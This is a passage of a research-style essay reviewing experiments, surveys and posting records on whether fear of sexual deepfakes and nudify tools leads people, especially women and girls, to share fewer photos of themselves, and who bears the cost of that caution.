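In *Behavioral contagion on social media*, Masur, DiFranzo and Bazarova (2021) built a working social network to test whether people show their faces because others do. It looked like Instagram but was for pictures of food. Participants thought they were testing a new site alongside other users, but the others were all bots, so the researchers could control how many posts showed the poster's face.

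In the first study, 576 adults scrolled through about 50 posts and then said how likely they would be to share pictures of themselves on the site. The table shows estimated answers on a scale from 1 to 7. "Careful" is how much thought people said they put into what they post.

| Posts showing the user's face | People of average carefulness | More careful people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.5 |
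| 20% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Most of the change came between 0% and 20%. Across all participants, the step from 20% to 80% did not significantly change what people intended. The least careful people were fairly willing to show their faces whatever the others did.

Masur and colleagues conclude that a minority can shift a norm, and they cite an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which about a quarter of a group was enough to overturn a convention. The influential minority on the food site was showing faces, so the result doesn't show that if a quarter of girls hide their faces, the rest will follow. It suggests that the share of posts showing faces could fall from 80% to 20% without putting many people off showing their own. A few friends who keep posting selfies may be enough to make selfies seem normal.

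The second study measured behaviour. In the spring of 2019, shortly before the first nudify program appeared, 526 people used the site for two days and posted their own pictures. Those who saw faces in 80% of posts had 5.4 times the odds of showing their own face as those who saw them in 5%. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.75 to 16.7, because only 8% of participants, about 44 people, showed a face. If the two groups were equal in size, that odds ratio means roughly 14% of the first group and 3% of the second showed a face. The 44 people include those who posted a picture of their child or younger sibling.

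The odds of showing a face were more than twice as high for women as for men. Privacy concerns and expected benefits, the two sides of the privacy calculus, did not significantly predict who showed one, though 44 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

Participants' beliefs about what others did, approved of and expected were so closely related that Masur and colleagues combined them into one measure. On an unfamiliar site, people apparently assumed that others approved of whatever was common. If pupils do the same with private accounts, a descriptive norm (what others do) could become an injunctive one (what others approve of) without anyone telling girls how to behave. But pupils can also learn what others approve of from gossip, parents and teachers, so the two norms may diverge more easily in a school than on a site full of strangers.

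### Likes and dislikes

A field experiment in Germany tested whether people say less when others can visibly disapprove. Participants had a week to discuss the threat of terrorism on a website. The researcher randomly gave them a version with no rating buttons, only like buttons, or both like and dislike buttons, and counted the words each person wrote. The analysis covered 559 people, about half the number planned.

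The preregistered analysis found no effect from the buttons, but it suited the data badly because 58% of participants wrote nothing and one wrote 3,198 words. A later analysis, designed for such lopsided counts, found that people wrote an average of 48 fewer words (45% less) when both buttons were present, though the plausible range was wide, from 10 to 93 fewer words. The like button alone had no clear effect.

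If the fall is real, the chance of a stranger's thumbs-down may be enough to keep people from commenting. The buttons did not measurably change privacy concerns, so they probably worked in some other way, such as by making people fear embarrassment. A girl might likewise stop posting because she expects classmates to sneer at her for being careless, even if she thinks a fake is unlikely. But choosing a better analysis after seeing the data makes a chance result more likely, and comments on terrorism are very different from selfies.

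The same experiment is also a rare test of the privacy calculus against actual behaviour. In the later analysis, people wrote 16 fewer words for each extra point of privacy concern on a seven-point scale, and 27 more for each extra point of benefit. The researcher could not assign concerns and benefits at random, and participants reported them only after the week ended, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Only 32% said they had actively weighed the pros and cons before writing. If the rest mostly followed habit or example, a norm may influence what people share more than a careful argument about risk does.

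### Warnings

A warning is the closest experimental equivalent of a news story about nudify tools. Ostendorf, Meier and Brand (2022), in *Self-Disclosure on Social Networks*, invited 551 people in Germany to post on a mock network about their daily life in the pandemic. For half of them, a red box directly above the form listed possible harms from other users, the platform or outside companies. Among those who saw the warning, 70% posted, compared with 80% of the others. After adjustment for other factors, the warning reduced the odds of posting by 40%.

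On average, people who posted revealed nearly the same amount of personal detail and feeling with or without the warning. Seeing other users' detailed posts did not significantly affect whether people posted, but those who did post after seeing them shared about eight pieces of information on their daily life and feelings, compared with about five for everyone else who posted. Fear may therefore affect whether a woman posts at all, while her friends' pictures may affect how much of herself she shows. However, the experiment involved only text, and a quarter of the people who posted made their post visible only to themselves.

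A warning on the posting form is also much harder to ignore than an article someone read last week. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues came closer to how people ordinarily encounter bad news. They followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023 and prompted them 19 times. At each prompt, the researchers randomly selected which participants received an account of how companies or governments collect people's data.

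People felt less comfortable disclosing personal information, searching for information and sharing opinions when they had just received such an account. Women were less comfortable than men overall, but the accounts did not measurably affect them more. This is good evidence that reports of a threat can cause unease, although Festic and colleagues measured comfort, not what people went on to post.

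People who received more accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who received fewer. This is weak evidence that each scare wears off before the next one arrives, because random assignment gave most people similar numbers of accounts. If every prompt worked like a coin toss, about five in six participants received between 7 and 12, which leaves little variation for detecting a cumulative effect.

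Monteiro, Wu and Das (2025) tested *Imago Obscura*, an AI image editor that points out privacy risks in a picture, such as a building that reveals where someone lives, and offers to blur or replace the risky part. In a laboratory, 15 people tried it on their own photos, including some they had already shared and others they had wanted to share but held back.

The tool made people more aware of risks. Some expected to share fewer pictures afterwards, but others felt confident enough to share more. After editing, participants' risk ratings fell by more than two points for pictures they had held back, but hardly changed for pictures they had already shared. Warning people about a risk and giving them a way to reduce it may therefore lead them to share some pictures they had kept private out of fear. The study had only 15 participants and no comparison group, so this is only a possibility to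 test.

The remedy would also work badly against nudify tools. Blurring a street sign protects someone's address, but nudify tools use the face and body, which are usually the point of the picture. Several participants rejected edits that made a photo look false. One explained, "I don't necessarily want people to know that I had a privacy concern." For her, visible caution was embarrassing, not something a norm had made respectable.

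Parents who post about their children are deciding for someone else, and a warning alone may not deter them. In an experiment with 246 parents, some watched a video about the dangers of posting pictures and stories about children, some watched it and wrote a summary, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Only the parents who wrote the summary became less willing to post, and this was true of harmless content as well as inappropriate content. The lesson did not change parents' views on asking a child's permission. Ordinary news coverage of deepfakes may have less effect than this experiment suggests, because most people who see a headline don't write a summary of it.

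None of these experiments warned people about synthetic intimate images and then recorded which photographs they posted. Researchers could fairly easily give half of a group a news story about nudify tools and the other half an equally alarming story about bank fraud. They could then count, with permission, the faces on everyone's public and private accounts over the next three months. They would need many participants, because most people post few pictures of themselves in a given week.

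### Do people blame the person in the picture?

Caution becomes an injunctive norm when people think less of someone who was not cautious. Eaton, Scott and colleagues come close to measuring this in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, a preregistered experiment run in November 2024 with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The image did not show a real person, but the researchers asked participants to imagine that somebody had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, used an app to make the person appear nude, and shared the result on the same platform.

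Participants then rated the victim's blame, the perpetrator's responsibility and the harm to the victim, all from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

| Average rating for creating the image | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame on the victim | 2.58 | 2.26 | 2.32 |
| Harm to the victim | 3.96 | 4.17 | 4.19 |

Ratings of the perpetrator's responsibility were well above 4 in all three countries, but the average rating of the victim's blame was about 2.4, even though participants could have chosen 1. The story mentioned nothing the victim had done except have a clothed picture on social media. Participants who blamed her must have held the picture against her, assumed something the story left out, or chosen a middling number without much thought.

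Eaton and colleagues found no significant difference in how much participants blamed female and male victims. They had expected participants to blame women more, because people often judge women more harshly for the same sexual behaviour. Male participants did not blame victims significantly more than female participants did, but they saw less harm and assigned less responsibility to the perpetrator. Participants rated the harm to female victims only about 0.15 points higher than the harm to male victims. American participants thought that making the image harmed the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11).

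The experiment doesn't show whether people blame victims for posting, because every victim in it had a picture on social media. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether the victim's account was public, or tell some participants that the picture came from her employer's staff page. If blame stayed at about 2.4 in every version, posting would have little effect on it.

A fake removes one common reason for blaming the victim, that she should not have taken a nude. People who still want to blame her would have to find fault with an ordinary photograph, which may be why the blame ratings are fairly low. If so, the ratings could rise as more people come to see ordinary photographs as risky.

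Among parents, by contrast, the norm has tended to favour posting. *Examining antecedents of parents' privacy concerns and mindful sharenting behaviors* describes posting about one's children as so common that people see parents who post nothing as the odd ones out. In an experiment with 176 mothers, influencers who limited what they showed of their children earned more admiration when they explained why, mainly because the explanation made the mothers empathise with them. A norm of caution could therefore start with people admiring those who are careful, well before they blame anyone for being careless.

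### How caution could spread

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how behaviour such as rioting spreads through a crowd. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. A person with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has. The model explains how two groups with almost the same attitudes can behave very differently.

Suppose ten friends all have public accounts, and their thresholds for going private are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Ana has the threshold of 0, so she goes private at once. Bea has a threshold of 2 and can see only one private account, so she stays public. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so the process stops with Ana.

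Now suppose someone fakes a nude of Bea's cousin, and Bea's threshold falls from 2 to 1. Ana goes private and Bea follows. Two accounts are now private, which is enough for the other friend with a threshold of 2. That makes three, which is enough for the next friend, and so on until all ten accounts are private.

| Thresholds | What changed | Private accounts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Starting point | 1 |
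| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Bea becomes slightly more cautious | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The six most reluctant friends become slightly more cautious, but not Bea | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, never, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Bea becomes more cautious, but one friend will never go private | 4 |

In the third row, nobody has changed her behaviour, although six people have changed their minds. A survey would find more caution there than in the second row, where all ten go private. In the fourth row, one friend who needs a public account, perhaps to sell her make-up services, stops going private from spreading beyond four people. The average level of fear is therefore a poor guide to what a particular group of friends will do.

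In this model, withdrawal might also outlast a scare. Suppose all ten accounts are private, and then Bea calms down and her threshold returns to 2. She still sees nine private accounts, so she keeps hers private too. A group that went private because of one frightening week could stay private for years, even if hardly anyone in it is still afraid.

Unlike the friends in this example, real friends pay more attention to some people than to others, and a girl who enjoys attention may post more once her rivals have stopped posting. Nobody has measured thresholds for hiding one's face, so the example shows how caution could spread but not how likely that is.

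The model also assumes that people know how many others have acted, but on social media they often can't tell. Suppose ten friends each post four pictures a month, two of which show their faces, so 20 of the 40 pictures in the feed show faces. If five friends stop posting, the feed shrinks to 20 pictures, but half still show faces, and anyone scrolling through it would think little had changed. If those five friends instead switched to pictures of food, faces would fall to 10 of 40, or 25%. People in Masur and colleagues' first study were still quite willing to show themselves when the share was lower than that, at 20%.

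Silent withdrawal may therefore spread slowly, because people see only those who are still posting. Caution will probably spread faster when people talk about it. *Should I Share That?* (Spottswood and Hancock, 2017) found that explicit information about other people's privacy settings could lead participants to choose stricter settings, while implicit cues had no effect. Teachers who tell girls at a school assembly to delete their photos are giving explicit information, and so is a friend who says that everyone has gone private.

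### Will fakes lose their sting?

This caution could be temporary. One argument is that once anyone can fake a nude of anyone, viewers will assume that any nude is fake, victims will have nothing to explain, and people will go back to posting as they please.

The argument is strongest where the harm depends on people believing the picture. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged the reputation of an innocent politician. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. If everybody already assumed that such material was fake, that assumption would in effect serve as a fact-check. It might even help people whose real intimate pictures leak, since they could plausibly say the pictures were fake.

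But people see serious harm even when they know a picture is fake. Eaton and colleagues told every participant that the image was a deepfake, and the average harm rating for female victims was still above 4 out of 5. Making the image was rated almost as harmful (4.17) as sharing it (4.22), so participants did not think the harm came mainly from other people seeing it. However, they rated both for the same case, so one answer may have influenced the other.

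These ratings can't show that a fake is as harmful as a real picture, because no participants rated a leaked real nude for comparison. Knowing that a picture is fake might reduce the perceived harm from 4.8 to 4.2, or not at all. The participants were also judging an imaginary stranger, so their ratings are a guide to stigma and sympathy but don't measure what victims go through.

The South Korean chat groups are also a problem for the argument, because their members can hardly have been fooled by fakes they had made or asked for. More scepticism about photographs would not stop a boy from humiliating a classmate, because others can look at a picture they know is fake and laugh, and she still has to sit in the same room with them the next day.

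Some people will also learn to doubt images later than others. The Bangladeshi women interviewed by Sultana and colleagues feared that people would believe a fake. A student in that position gains little from classmates who know about nudify tools if the uncle who decides whether she stays at university has never heard of them. In families like hers, fakes would become less harmful only when the least informed people with power over her had learned to doubt such images.

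Even if each fake hurt less, the expected harm could grow. If fakes became ten times as common and half as painful, the expected harm would be five times as high, and people would have more reason to hide their pictures.

Sexual deepfakes had been in the news for almost seven years when Eaton and colleagues ran their experiment, and people still rated the harm as high. Nobody asked the same questions in 2018, so the ratings may already have fallen. Researchers could find out whether people are getting used to fakes by repeating the experiment every few years and telling some participants that the picture is a leaked real one. If people were getting used to fakes, the harm ratings for fakes would fall over time while those for real pictures stayed the same. Researchers would need to ask victims separately whether they were getting used to fakes too.

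## Records of what people post

In late 2025, about 15% of American teenagers said they were posting fewer pictures of themselves and were worried about sexual deepfakes. If they are right, their accounts should contain fewer new pictures than they otherwise would, which records of posting can help check. However, people were hiding things from strangers online long before nudify tools existed.

### Facebook profiles from 2005 to 2011

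*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides an unusually long record, following the Facebook profiles of 5,076 members of the Carnegie Mellon University network in Pittsburgh. Most were undergraduates at the start, and 61% were men. The researchers took seven snapshots between November 2005 and May 2011, each time from an account that belonged to the network but had no friends on the site. They called the information they could see this way public. It was also visible to thousands of students, staff and graduates whom the profile's owner might never have met.

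The researchers began with 6,142 valid profiles and left out 1,066 that they could not capture in every snapshot. Most of these were missing from only one snapshot, which makes download errors a more likely explanation than people leaving Facebook.

The snapshots covered twelve profile fields. The table shows the share of people who made six of them public.

| Field | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Turned into a public link in 2010 |
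|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% | No |
| Political affiliation | 60% | 14% | 8% | 6% | No |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% | No |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% | Yes |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% | Yes |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% | Yes |

Public sharing of all twelve profile fields fell between 2005 and 2009. The steepest drop came between March 2008 and October 2009, when the share of people showing each of eleven fields fell by 59% to 70%. The similar drops suggest that many people hid their whole profile at once instead of choosing item by item. Someone who hid her profile to protect her phone number would also have hidden her photographs, whether or not she was worried about them.

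Stutzman and colleagues couldn't tell directly whether a person had deleted her birthdate or restricted who could see it. They think most people restricted it, because surveys from those years also found more users choosing stricter settings. In this case, what people said about their privacy and what they did changed in the same direction.

Facebook caused the reversal after 2009. The company introduced new privacy settings in December 2009, and in April 2010 it began turning fields such as hometown and favourite music into links to Facebook pages, which were public by default. The screen offering the change had options for "Link All" and "Ask Me Later" but none for refusing. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Facebook had overridden people's earlier choices with the December 2009 settings without properly telling them.

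We can estimate the redesign's effect by using the fields that Facebook left alone as a comparison. Between the 2009 and 2010 snapshots, average public sharing of the six fields that clearly became links rose from 15.0% to 29.4%, while the average for five fields that did not become links fell from 12.4% to 10.2%. If the linked fields would otherwise have fallen by the same 2.2 points, the redesign raised public sharing of those fields by about 17 points. A researcher who saw only the increase might have concluded that students had stopped worrying about privacy.

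Stutzman and colleagues also argue that people told their friends more while telling strangers less. Their evidence is indirect, since they never saw anyone's private posts. By 2012 a profile had more than three times as many fields as in 2005, and status updates and photo tags had given people something new to share every day. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount the average user shared was doubling each year. Because public sharing had fallen, Stutzman and colleagues infer that most of the extra material went to friends. Their inference is plausible, although Facebook had an interest in announcing growth.

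The "silent listeners" of the title are Facebook, the makers of apps and, indirectly, advertisers, all of whom benefited from what people posted for their friends. Stutzman and colleagues cite an analysis of popular Facebook apps, which found that the apps had requested access to users' photos nearly 25 million times.

The twelve fields did not include photographs, and early Facebook users at one university are hardly typical of people who post today. But these students reduced what they shared publicly about a decade before the first nudify program, so even a steep fall in public photographs since 2019 would not show that nudify tools were the cause.

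### British adults and children

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, surveys people every year about what they do online. The answers are still self-reported, but respondents only have to describe their present habits, and Ofcom can compare the results from one year to the next. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) has the latest figures for adults, and its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) has the earlier series on videos and multiple profiles. Ofcom's figures for children come from *Children and Parents* (2025) and *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026).

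| Group | Behaviour | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult social media users | Post, share or comment | 61% (2024) | 49% (2025) |
| Adult internet users | Upload videos they have made | 28% (2022) | 35% (2024) |
| Adult internet users | Have several profiles on one platform | 22% (2022) | 21% (2024) |
| Social media users aged 8–17 | Post, share or comment | 29% (2024) | 34% (2026 report) |
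| Active social media users aged 16–17 | Post | 85% (2023) | 76% (2024) |

The first row, which made headlines, is weak evidence that people show less of themselves. Ofcom calls the trend only "indicative" because it changed its methods. The question also combines posting with commenting and sharing, so someone who stops arguing under news stories counts the same as someone who stops posting selfies. Over the same period, the share of adults exploring new websites fell from 70% to 56%. Fear of fakes can't explain that fall, so the new methods or a general loss of enthusiasm may explain both. The fieldwork also ended on November 28, 2025, just before the wave of Grok images.

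The increase in home-made videos points the other way, and it happened while nudify tools were becoming better and cheaper, though these videos may not show people. In 2024, men were more likely than women to upload their own videos (38% against 31%), even though slightly more women used social media. But men were also more likely to say that they uploaded videos because they liked "to be seen and heard online", so fear may not be the reason for the gap. One year's figures also can't show whether the gap has widened since nudify tools appeared, which is what matters here.

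Some people have moved to less permanent or more private ways of posting instead of stopping. Among the roughly 20 adults Ofcom interviews every year, some had given up posting, while others preferred Instagram Stories, which disappear, to permanent posts on their profile. Matt Navarra, a social media expert, told the BBC that people are turning to private spaces such as group chats, according to DESIblitz. Among people aged 16 to 24 with several profiles on one platform, 40% had one for their closest friends and another for a wider circle. But the share of all adults with several profiles hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, so this way of narrowing the audience doesn't seem to be spreading.

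Children as a whole show no fall in posting like the one among adults. The share who post, share or comment was slightly higher in the 2026 report than in 2024, though two readings are too few to establish a rise. Ofcom's *Children's usage of livestreaming* (2026) found that 28% of those aged 8 to 17 had livestreamed their own videos. If the report's 19% figure is a share of all children, 19% had done so recently enough to count as current creators. The fall in posting among active 16- and 17-year-olds is more consistent with a retreat from posting. However, only 38% of social media users that age counted as active in 2024, so active users who posted made up about 29% of all users that age.

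In 2024, 21% of teenagers with a profile on a social media, video or messaging service said it included a photo of themselves that anyone could see. Ofcom asked this for the first time that year, and it is a more direct measure of the photos available for manipulation than the figures on "active" users. If Ofcom repeats the question and reports results for girls and boys separately, the answers will be much more useful than those figures.

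### Following the same teenagers

Ofcom also commissions a small study, *Children's Media Lives*, that checks what children say against what they do. For the 2026 report, researchers interviewed 17 children between November 2025 and March 2026. Fifteen of them also kept diaries, and researchers followed those children's social media accounts. Most preferred watching other people's content to making their own. When they did share, they tended to repost or use a format that disappears.

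Suzy is an example of why stated worry and observed behaviour need to be measured separately. At 13, she told the researchers that whenever she posted, "I always feel like someone's gonna say something about it at school." At 14, she was still regularly posting about her friendships.

Taylor, who joined the study at 13, did start sharing less. By 14 she had deleted or hidden her early posts because she found them "cringey", and at 15 she kept most of her TikTok videos as drafts. She explained, "I'll look back in a month or two and I'll regret posting it." Someone who saw only her account might think she was reacting to nudify tools, which were spreading at the time, but that isn't the reason she gave.

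### Germany in April 2026

In a German Women's Council survey, 67% of women said they changed their behaviour online because they worried about digital violence. Other German data help to test this finding. In April 2026, while the council's survey was also under way, the Bavarian research institute bidt commissioned a survey of 2,500 internet users aged 16 and over. According to bidt's *Verbot Sozialer Medien für Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026), only 12% of them used no social media, and only 5% of those aged 16 to 29. Women tended to spend slightly more time on social media than men.

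This makes it very unlikely that most German women have left social media, but they may still have stopped posting pictures, since a woman can scroll for two hours a day without sharing any. Like the council's survey, bidt's covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether women used to spend more time on social media.

### Other reasons to post less

Joseph Oxlade, a senior research manager at Ofcom, told the Guardian that worries about the misuse of personal information, including photos, had contributed to people becoming more selective, according to PetaPixel's *Social Media Users are Less Active on Platforms* (2026). "Misuse" could mean AI manipulation, but it could also mean a stolen profile picture on a scam account. Oxlade also named a cause unrelated to fear, the rise of video apps such as TikTok.

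On these apps, people mostly watch strangers who are good at making videos. In Ofcom's interviews, adults who used TikTok said they saw mainly posts by creators and few from friends and family. A holiday snapshot looks out of place in such a feed, and fewer friends will see it, so the benefit of posting falls even if the risk stays the same. This drop in benefit should affect both men and women, and pictures of food as well as faces.

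Fatigue would also reduce all kinds of posting. In Ofcom's surveys, the share of online adults who thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 59%, and two thirds said they sometimes spent too long on their devices. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found that 25% felt freer to be themselves online than offline, down from 30% a year earlier. People who feel this way may post less even if they aren't afraid of anyone.

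Concern about employers is harder to separate from concern about fakes. In 2025, 49% of British adults worried that their posts could cause them problems in future, up from 43%. Most people probably think of an employer finding a tactless joke years later, but the wording could also cover someone misusing a photograph. The preference for disappearing posts fits the worry about employers better, because a Story disappears long before a future employer might look for it, but anyone who sees it can still take a screenshot and misuse the image.

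Fear of judgement is the explanation hardest to separate from fear of nudify tools, because it also concerns people's looks and seems to affect girls more. South West Londoner reports Ofcom figures showing that 38% of girls and 29% of boys felt constant pressure to be popular online. A first-year secondary school pupil told the paper that the time to post was when "my hair is nice and my skin is clear". A fall in girls' selfies is therefore not enough to show that girls fear nudify tools, even if boys' selfies have not fallen.

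Unwanted messages are another reason to make an account private. Of the bad experiences bidt's survey asked about, they were by far the most common, and fakes of the respondent were the least common. Women tended to report bad experiences more often than men.

Laws and age checks can also change the records. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 51% of British children aged 8 to 17 on popular services had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before new safety duties took effect. Britain has announced restrictions for under-16s from early 2027, and 66% of bidt's respondents favoured banning social media for children under 14. If a ban removes a 15-year-old's account, her pictures disappear from the records whether or not she was afraid to share them. Researchers also can't assume that the ages listed on accounts are correct. Caleb,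 a nine-year-old in Ofcom's study, had a Roblox account that listed him as 16 or 17.

### Isolating the effect of image abuse

Most of these rival explanations involve gradual change, while people hear about a widely reported case of image abuse within days. Researchers could use this difference in timing by applying difference-in-differences, the method used above to study Facebook's redesign. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that had reason to react.

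Suppose researchers are already recording what 1,000 women and 1,000 men post online, with their permission, when newspapers report that men in their city have faked nudes of hundreds of local women. The researchers count how many new public photos participants post showing their own faces in the eight weeks before the news and the eight weeks after. These numbers are invented.

| Public face photos per person | Eight weeks before | Eight weeks after | Change |
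|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Men | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.8 |

Women went from posting four photographs each to three, but men also posted slightly less, perhaps because the weather turned or a popular app changed its feed. If women would otherwise have changed by the same amount as men, they would have posted 3.8 photographs each. On that assumption, the news reduced women's posting by 0.8 photographs each, or about a fifth.

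The calculation assumes that the number of photographs posted would have changed by the same amount for women and men. If it would have changed by the same percentage instead, women would have posted 3.68 photographs, and the estimated effect would shrink to 0.68. Researchers should choose between these assumptions before they see the data.

Researchers should also count food pictures and pictures shared with close friends, to see whether women were posting less of everything or had only moved their selfies to a smaller audience.

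The most serious threat to the estimate is that the trends for women and men already differed before the news. If women's public face photographs had been falling by 0.5 every eight weeks and men's by 0.1, half of the estimated effect would have happened anyway. Researchers can check for this by repeating the comparison for earlier dates on which nothing happened, where the effect should be close to zero if the trends were the same. Comparing the same weeks in the previous year would also help show seasonal differences. For example, if women post more holiday pictures than men and the news broke at the end of summer, women's photographs could have fallen more even without the news.

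Another event at the same time could ruin the comparison if it affected women and men differently. A platform might make women's accounts private by default that week, or a stalking case might be in the news. Some men may also hide pictures of themselves because they fear fakes, or take down photos of themselves with a girlfriend. Subtracting the men's change would then make the effect on women look too small. Comparing girls at a school where pupils know of a faked-photo case with girls at similar schools elsewhere would avoid that problem, as long as the news hadn't reached the other schools.

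Deletions can bias the estimate in a less obvious way. Suppose researchers start collecting only after the news breaks, when frightened women have already deleted some of their earlier pictures. The count for the weeks before the news would then be too low, say 3.2 instead of 4.0. Women's apparent change would be −0.2, the same as men's, so the estimated effect would be zero even though women had started sharing less. Researchers therefore need regular snapshots that begin before anyone knows there will be an incident, like those from Carnegie Mellon.

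Women who make their accounts private can distort the result in the same direction. If researchers drop every account they can no longer see, they keep the women who reacted least. Researchers should keep the women who went private in the sample and record that they now post no public photographs.

Even a sound study would measure only the response to one incident. Women who had gradually withdrawn since 2019 would already be posting less in the weeks before the news, so the study would miss their withdrawal. A finding of no change could mean that nobody cared, or that the most frightened women had already stopped posting.

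Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) uses a related method to study the people who make and request fakes. It compares activity on several websites with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other data series that estimates what would probably have happened without a regulatory or platform change. After a US bill passed in late April 2025, users of one site made about 103 more posts a week in the "AI-generated" category than the synthetic control predicted. A similar comparison for the women in the source photographs would need records of their uploads, deletions and changes to who can see their posts, which social media companies are best placed to supply.

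## Who bears the cost of adapting

When a boy fakes a nude of a classmate, she suffers the harm of being targeted. When forty other girls hear about it and take down their pictures, they bear an adaptation cost, which is whatever people lose or spend to avoid becoming a target, whether or not anyone would have targeted them. Each of the forty probably loses far less than the victim, but their losses add up and continue for as long as they stay cautious. Records of posting could at best show how many pictures people have stopped sharing, not what they lose by it.

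The people who adapt may not be the people most often attacked. In a large survey published in November 2026, men reported fakes more often than women did.

### Why more men than women report fakes

Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Melbourne led a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced this abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to. The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women. The abuse was more common among younger people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), which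 also reports that Google helped fund the research.

Studies of the images themselves suggest the reverse. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, cites an estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those depict women. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) cites research by the non-profit AI Forensics estimating that 95% of attempts to sexualise pictures with popular image-editing tools targeted women.

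Both findings can be true, because the survey counts people while the other studies count images or attempts. Suppose blackmailers threaten ten men with one fake each and never publish the fakes, while forum members post 50 fakes of each of four women. Men then make up 71% of the victims, close to their share in the RMIT survey, but all 200 published fakes show women.

Threats probably explain part of the gap. RMIT University's *1 in 7 adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* (2024) reports on a survey of more than 16,000 adults in which men were more likely than women to report sexual extortion. Victims of blackmail always know about it because the blackmailer has to contact them, while a woman whose colleague makes a fake for his own use may never find out. Henry thinks the true scale could be greater for this reason. But even if every male victim knew, women's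 true rate would match men's only if nearly two thirds of female victims were unaware.

Men also report more fakes than women do when surveys leave out threats. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, cite two earlier surveys in which men were more likely to say that someone had created a fake or altered intimate image of them. Their own mid-2023 survey covered all kinds of image abuse, including leaks of real pictures, and found the same overall rate for both sexes, so a large excess of men is not typical of image abuse as a whole.

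Some answers may be mistaken or flippant. If 4% of men and 1% of women ticked the box without reading it, that would account for nearly half the gap. A man might also count a picture his friends made as a joke. But almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey said the experience affected some part of their lives, such as their health, relationships, work or finances, so most were probably not describing a joke.

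Women reported worse effects, including more fear for their safety. Since men were 2.7 times as likely to report the abuse, women as a group would bear more of the harm only if the average female victim suffered more than 2.7 times as much as the average male victim. Earlier findings conflict. Umbach and colleagues cite one study in which female victims had worse psychological wellbeing than other women while male victims were no worse off than other men, and another in which male victims had far more psychological problems than other men.

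Most research on caution concerns women. If men are quietly locking their accounts because of blackmailers, hardly anyone has noticed.

### Putting a price on caution

Economists sometimes estimate pollution's harm from what people spend to avoid it, which they call defensive spending. If a family pays £100 a year for bottled water because its tap water is dirty, it must expect drinking the tap water to cause at least £100 worth of harm. The full harm is usually greater, since the family still washes in the water.

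The same reasoning applies to things people give up. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 girls, each expects fakes to do her £50 of harm a year, averaged over the small chance of a disaster. Going private would cost each girl £20 in lost fun and contact, and she believes it would cut the expected harm to £20. She goes private because avoiding £30 of harm is worth more to her than the £20 she gives up. An economist who knew only about the £20 sacrifice could say that the threat costs her at least £20 a year. The full cost is £40, because she still expects £20 of harm after going private.

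This lower bound depends on the girl's own beliefs, which may be wrong. It is too high if she went private partly to escape spam, because fakes then account for only part of the £20. If a teacher made her go private, we can't infer from her sacrifice how much harm she expected. People who can't protect themselves give up nothing, so a researcher who added up sacrifices would record their loss as zero.

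### What girls give up

A girl who makes her account private keeps her close friends as an audience. She mainly loses people she barely knows, such as a swimmer from another school who would have found her account after a race. She loses more if she posts fewer pictures, because teenagers work out who they are partly by trying out things like a haircut or a dance routine in front of others. If she deletes the account, she may also miss jokes and party invitations. Nobody seems to have asked the American teenagers who said they were posting less what they had missed as a result.

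Friends bear some of the loss. If one girl in a picture of four asks the others to take it down, it disappears from all four albums.

Some girls, though, could lose almost nothing by adapting, or even benefit. A girl who posts mainly because everyone else does might be relieved if people stopped expecting it of her. But her relief wouldn't make up for what a dancer who loves performing would lose.

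### Women whose work is public

Posetti, Williams and colleagues surveyed 641 women in 119 countries in late 2025 for the UN Women report *Tipping point* (2026). The respondents were journalists, activists, writers and others who communicate with the public. Of these women, 41% reported censoring themselves on social media because of online violence, and 19% reported doing so at work.

| Profession | Self-censor on social media | Self-censor at work |
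|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 45% | 22% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 43% | 20% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 50% | 26% |
| All respondents | 41% | 19% |

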